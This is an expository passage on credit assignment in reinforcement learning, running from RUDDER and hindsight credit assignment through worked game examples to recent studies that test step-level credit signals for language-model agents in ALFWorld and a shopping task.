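RUDDER's redistribution leaves the total reward of every game unchanged, so each strategy keeps the same average reward and the best strategy stays the best. In artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than methods trained on final results, and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. It also improved scores in Atari games, most clearly in those with long delays.

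However, the guarantee holds no matter how badly the reward is divided. Giving all of it to the wrong move would change neither the total nor the best strategy, although learning might be slow.

RUDDER can also credit the wrong move when its predictor is good. Suppose the training games come from a strong and a weak version of a chess program, and only the strong version opens with the queen's pawn. The prediction will jump after that first move because the move reveals which version is playing. RUDDER would reward the opening, even if the strong version would have won just as often with any other first move.

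### Hindsight credit: how likely was this move, given the result?

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues also published in 2019, asks whether knowing the result makes it more likely that the player chose a particular move. For a game with a single result z, one version of the method gives the move this credit:

**(1 − p / h) · z**

Here p is the probability that the player chooses the move, and h is the probability that she chose it, given the result. If the result is independent of the move, h equals p and the credit is 0.

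Suppose a player tries two moves in 100 games each, and wins 90 games with the first move and 60 with the second.

| Move | p | h after a win | Credit in a win | Credit in a loss | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.17 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |

Her overall chance of winning is 0.75, so the averages match each move's advantage, 0.90 − 0.75 and 0.60 − 0.75. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that this holds in general if the probabilities are right. Another version uses a later position instead of the result and can also assign credit to moves the player didn't choose. In a small test problem with a shortcut that the program seldom took, this gave a better estimate of the shortcut's value than ordinary sampling.

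In the table, every win with the second move earns −0.25, even when the opponent would have refuted the first move and the second was the only way to win. The formula uses only the move and the result, so it gives the same value to a game that the player won despite her choice.

### Right on average and wrong about one game

Suppose a learning program takes one, two or three stones from ten equally often. Both players still make mistakes later on, so the program wins 60% of the time after taking two and 30% of the time after either of the other moves. Its average is 40%. A simple training rule gives the move a credit equal to the result minus this average:

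| Move from ten | Credit after a win | Credit after a loss | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take two | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Take one or three | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Training on these credits makes the program take two more often, as intended. But the rule penalizes the only correct move in 40% of the games where the program takes two, and rewards a losing move in 30% of the games where it takes one or three. Attributions that were wrong this often would be useless to someone reviewing individual games.

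We can't even use the credits to identify reliably which move in a game mattered most. In a common family of methods called policy gradients, the program changes the probability of each move in proportion to its credit. We can subtract any number b from the credits at a position without changing the average update, provided b doesn't depend on the move chosen. The subtraction changes the average update by b times Σ p · ∇log p. This sum equals the gradient of Σ p, which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1.

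Suppose the program wins a game, and a win counts as 1. If we subtract 0.9 from that result at move 10 and 0.3 at move 30, the moves get credits of 0.1 and 0.7. Swapping the two numbers swaps the credits. The two choices therefore rank the moves in opposite orders, even though their updates are equally good on average. One choice may still give noisier updates than the other.

Learning programs use rough attribution in training because accurate attribution would take too much computation. AlphaZero's chess training took about 44 million games. At 80 moves per game, replaying each move once with an alternative would have added about 3.5 billion games, and a single replay would be weak evidence about a move when the players choose at random. Someone who wants to understand one game can run thousands of replays, and has no other games over which the errors can cancel.

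### Evidence from language-model agents

Most recent work on this problem is about language models that learn to carry out multi-step tasks, not about board games. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on assigning credit in such training. Zhang warns against using the word "credit" for several different quantities, including how well a step predicts success, how sensible it looks and how much it causally contributed.

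Chenchen Zhang also shows that we may not be able to tell from a log of actions and results even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent does A when a hidden coin lands heads and B when it lands tails, and the agent always succeeds. The log would be the same whether A always works and B fails on heads, or B always works and A fails on tails. To find out which is true, we would have to restore the whole situation, including the coin, and try the other action. This is easier in chess, where the position is fully visible.

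A widely used training method, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit: the attempt's result minus the group's average. This is the rule from the stone-game example, so it also penalizes good steps in failed attempts. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for each step by asking another model whether the step made progress. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0%. The scoring model is given the attempt's result, and the higher success rate doesn't show whether its scores identify the steps that caused that result.

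Their online shopping task shows that sensible judgements of single steps can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases deserve low scores, while its searches look reasonable. Training on those scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying something. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

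Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, checked scores of this general kind against replays of 50 ALFWorld runs by a language model. At each turn, Zhang repeated the model's action at least three times and tried four other actions the model might have chosen, letting the model finish the task each time. The difference in success rates measured the action's contribution. The difference was nonzero at 30.5% of the 1,768 turns where the test was possible, though with so few replays a zero often rules out only very large effects.

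| Signal | How it compared with the replays |
|---|---|
| Another language model's score for each step | Weak agreement: a typical rank correlation of 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.17 |
| How much more likely the action looks once the model knows the result | No detectable agreement: 0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.08 |
| The model's own lack of confidence | Flagged 13.1% of all turns and caught 11.9% of those that mattered |

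The scores from the other language model agreed with the replays 60% of the time on whether a step was better or worse than usual for its run, where chance is 50%. An early reading of the audit, that all three signals were no better than chance, is therefore too strong for these scores. However, their rank correlation overlaps with what randomly shuffled scores gave, so it is unclear how useful they are for finding the important steps.

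The signal in the second row comes from a version of hindsight credit assignment for language models, whose developers report strong training results on ALFWorld. The original formula needs the true probability of each action given the result, but this version uses the model's estimate. These estimates mostly followed how likely the action had seemed before the result was known, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In one run, the model tried to take the same cloth four times in a row, although the first attempt had done nothing. The signal indicated almost complete confidence in the repeated attempts, while the replays showed that some of them helped and one hurt.

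This is the closest these experiments come to a signal that trains well but misattributes credit in single runs, and the evidence is limited. Haiyue Zhang tested one environment and couldn't reproduce a training gain with any signal, including the final result alone. The training test could detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more, so it doesn't show whether more faithful credit would train a better agent.

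Other methods use replays during training, which brings them closer to attribution. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents Prover, a method in which a language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks a stretch of a successful one that may have made the difference. Prover then restores the situation before and after that stretch and lets the agent finish the task several times from each point. If the agent succeeds more often from the later point, the steps in between get extra credit. Across three environments, Prover achieved relative improvements over GRPO of 9.9% and 7.1% for two sizes of model.

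The language model only chooses which stretches of a run to test, so a bad choice wastes some replays but doesn't directly earn credit. Chance can still give credit to a stretch that makes no difference. If the agent succeeds half the time from either end of such a stretch, and makes eight attempts from each, the success rate will be higher from the later end about 40% of the time, and the stretch will get a bonus. Jung and colleagues can tolerate this, because useful stretches get bonuses more often and larger ones. Someone explaining a single run would need many more attempts.

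*TrajEvolve* (2026) tests the steps of one successful ALFWorld run at a time. It removes a step, repeats the remaining recorded actions and calls the step necessary if the task then fails. In its example, the agent has to visit a countertop before it can take a knife, clean it and put it away, so that visit is necessary, while two earlier visits to other places turn out to be redundant. *TrajEvolve* also uses these labels to train a model to recognize useful steps. The labels are correct for this run under the replay rule, but the method has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the agent had picked up two knives and either would have been enough, the test would label both pickups redundant.
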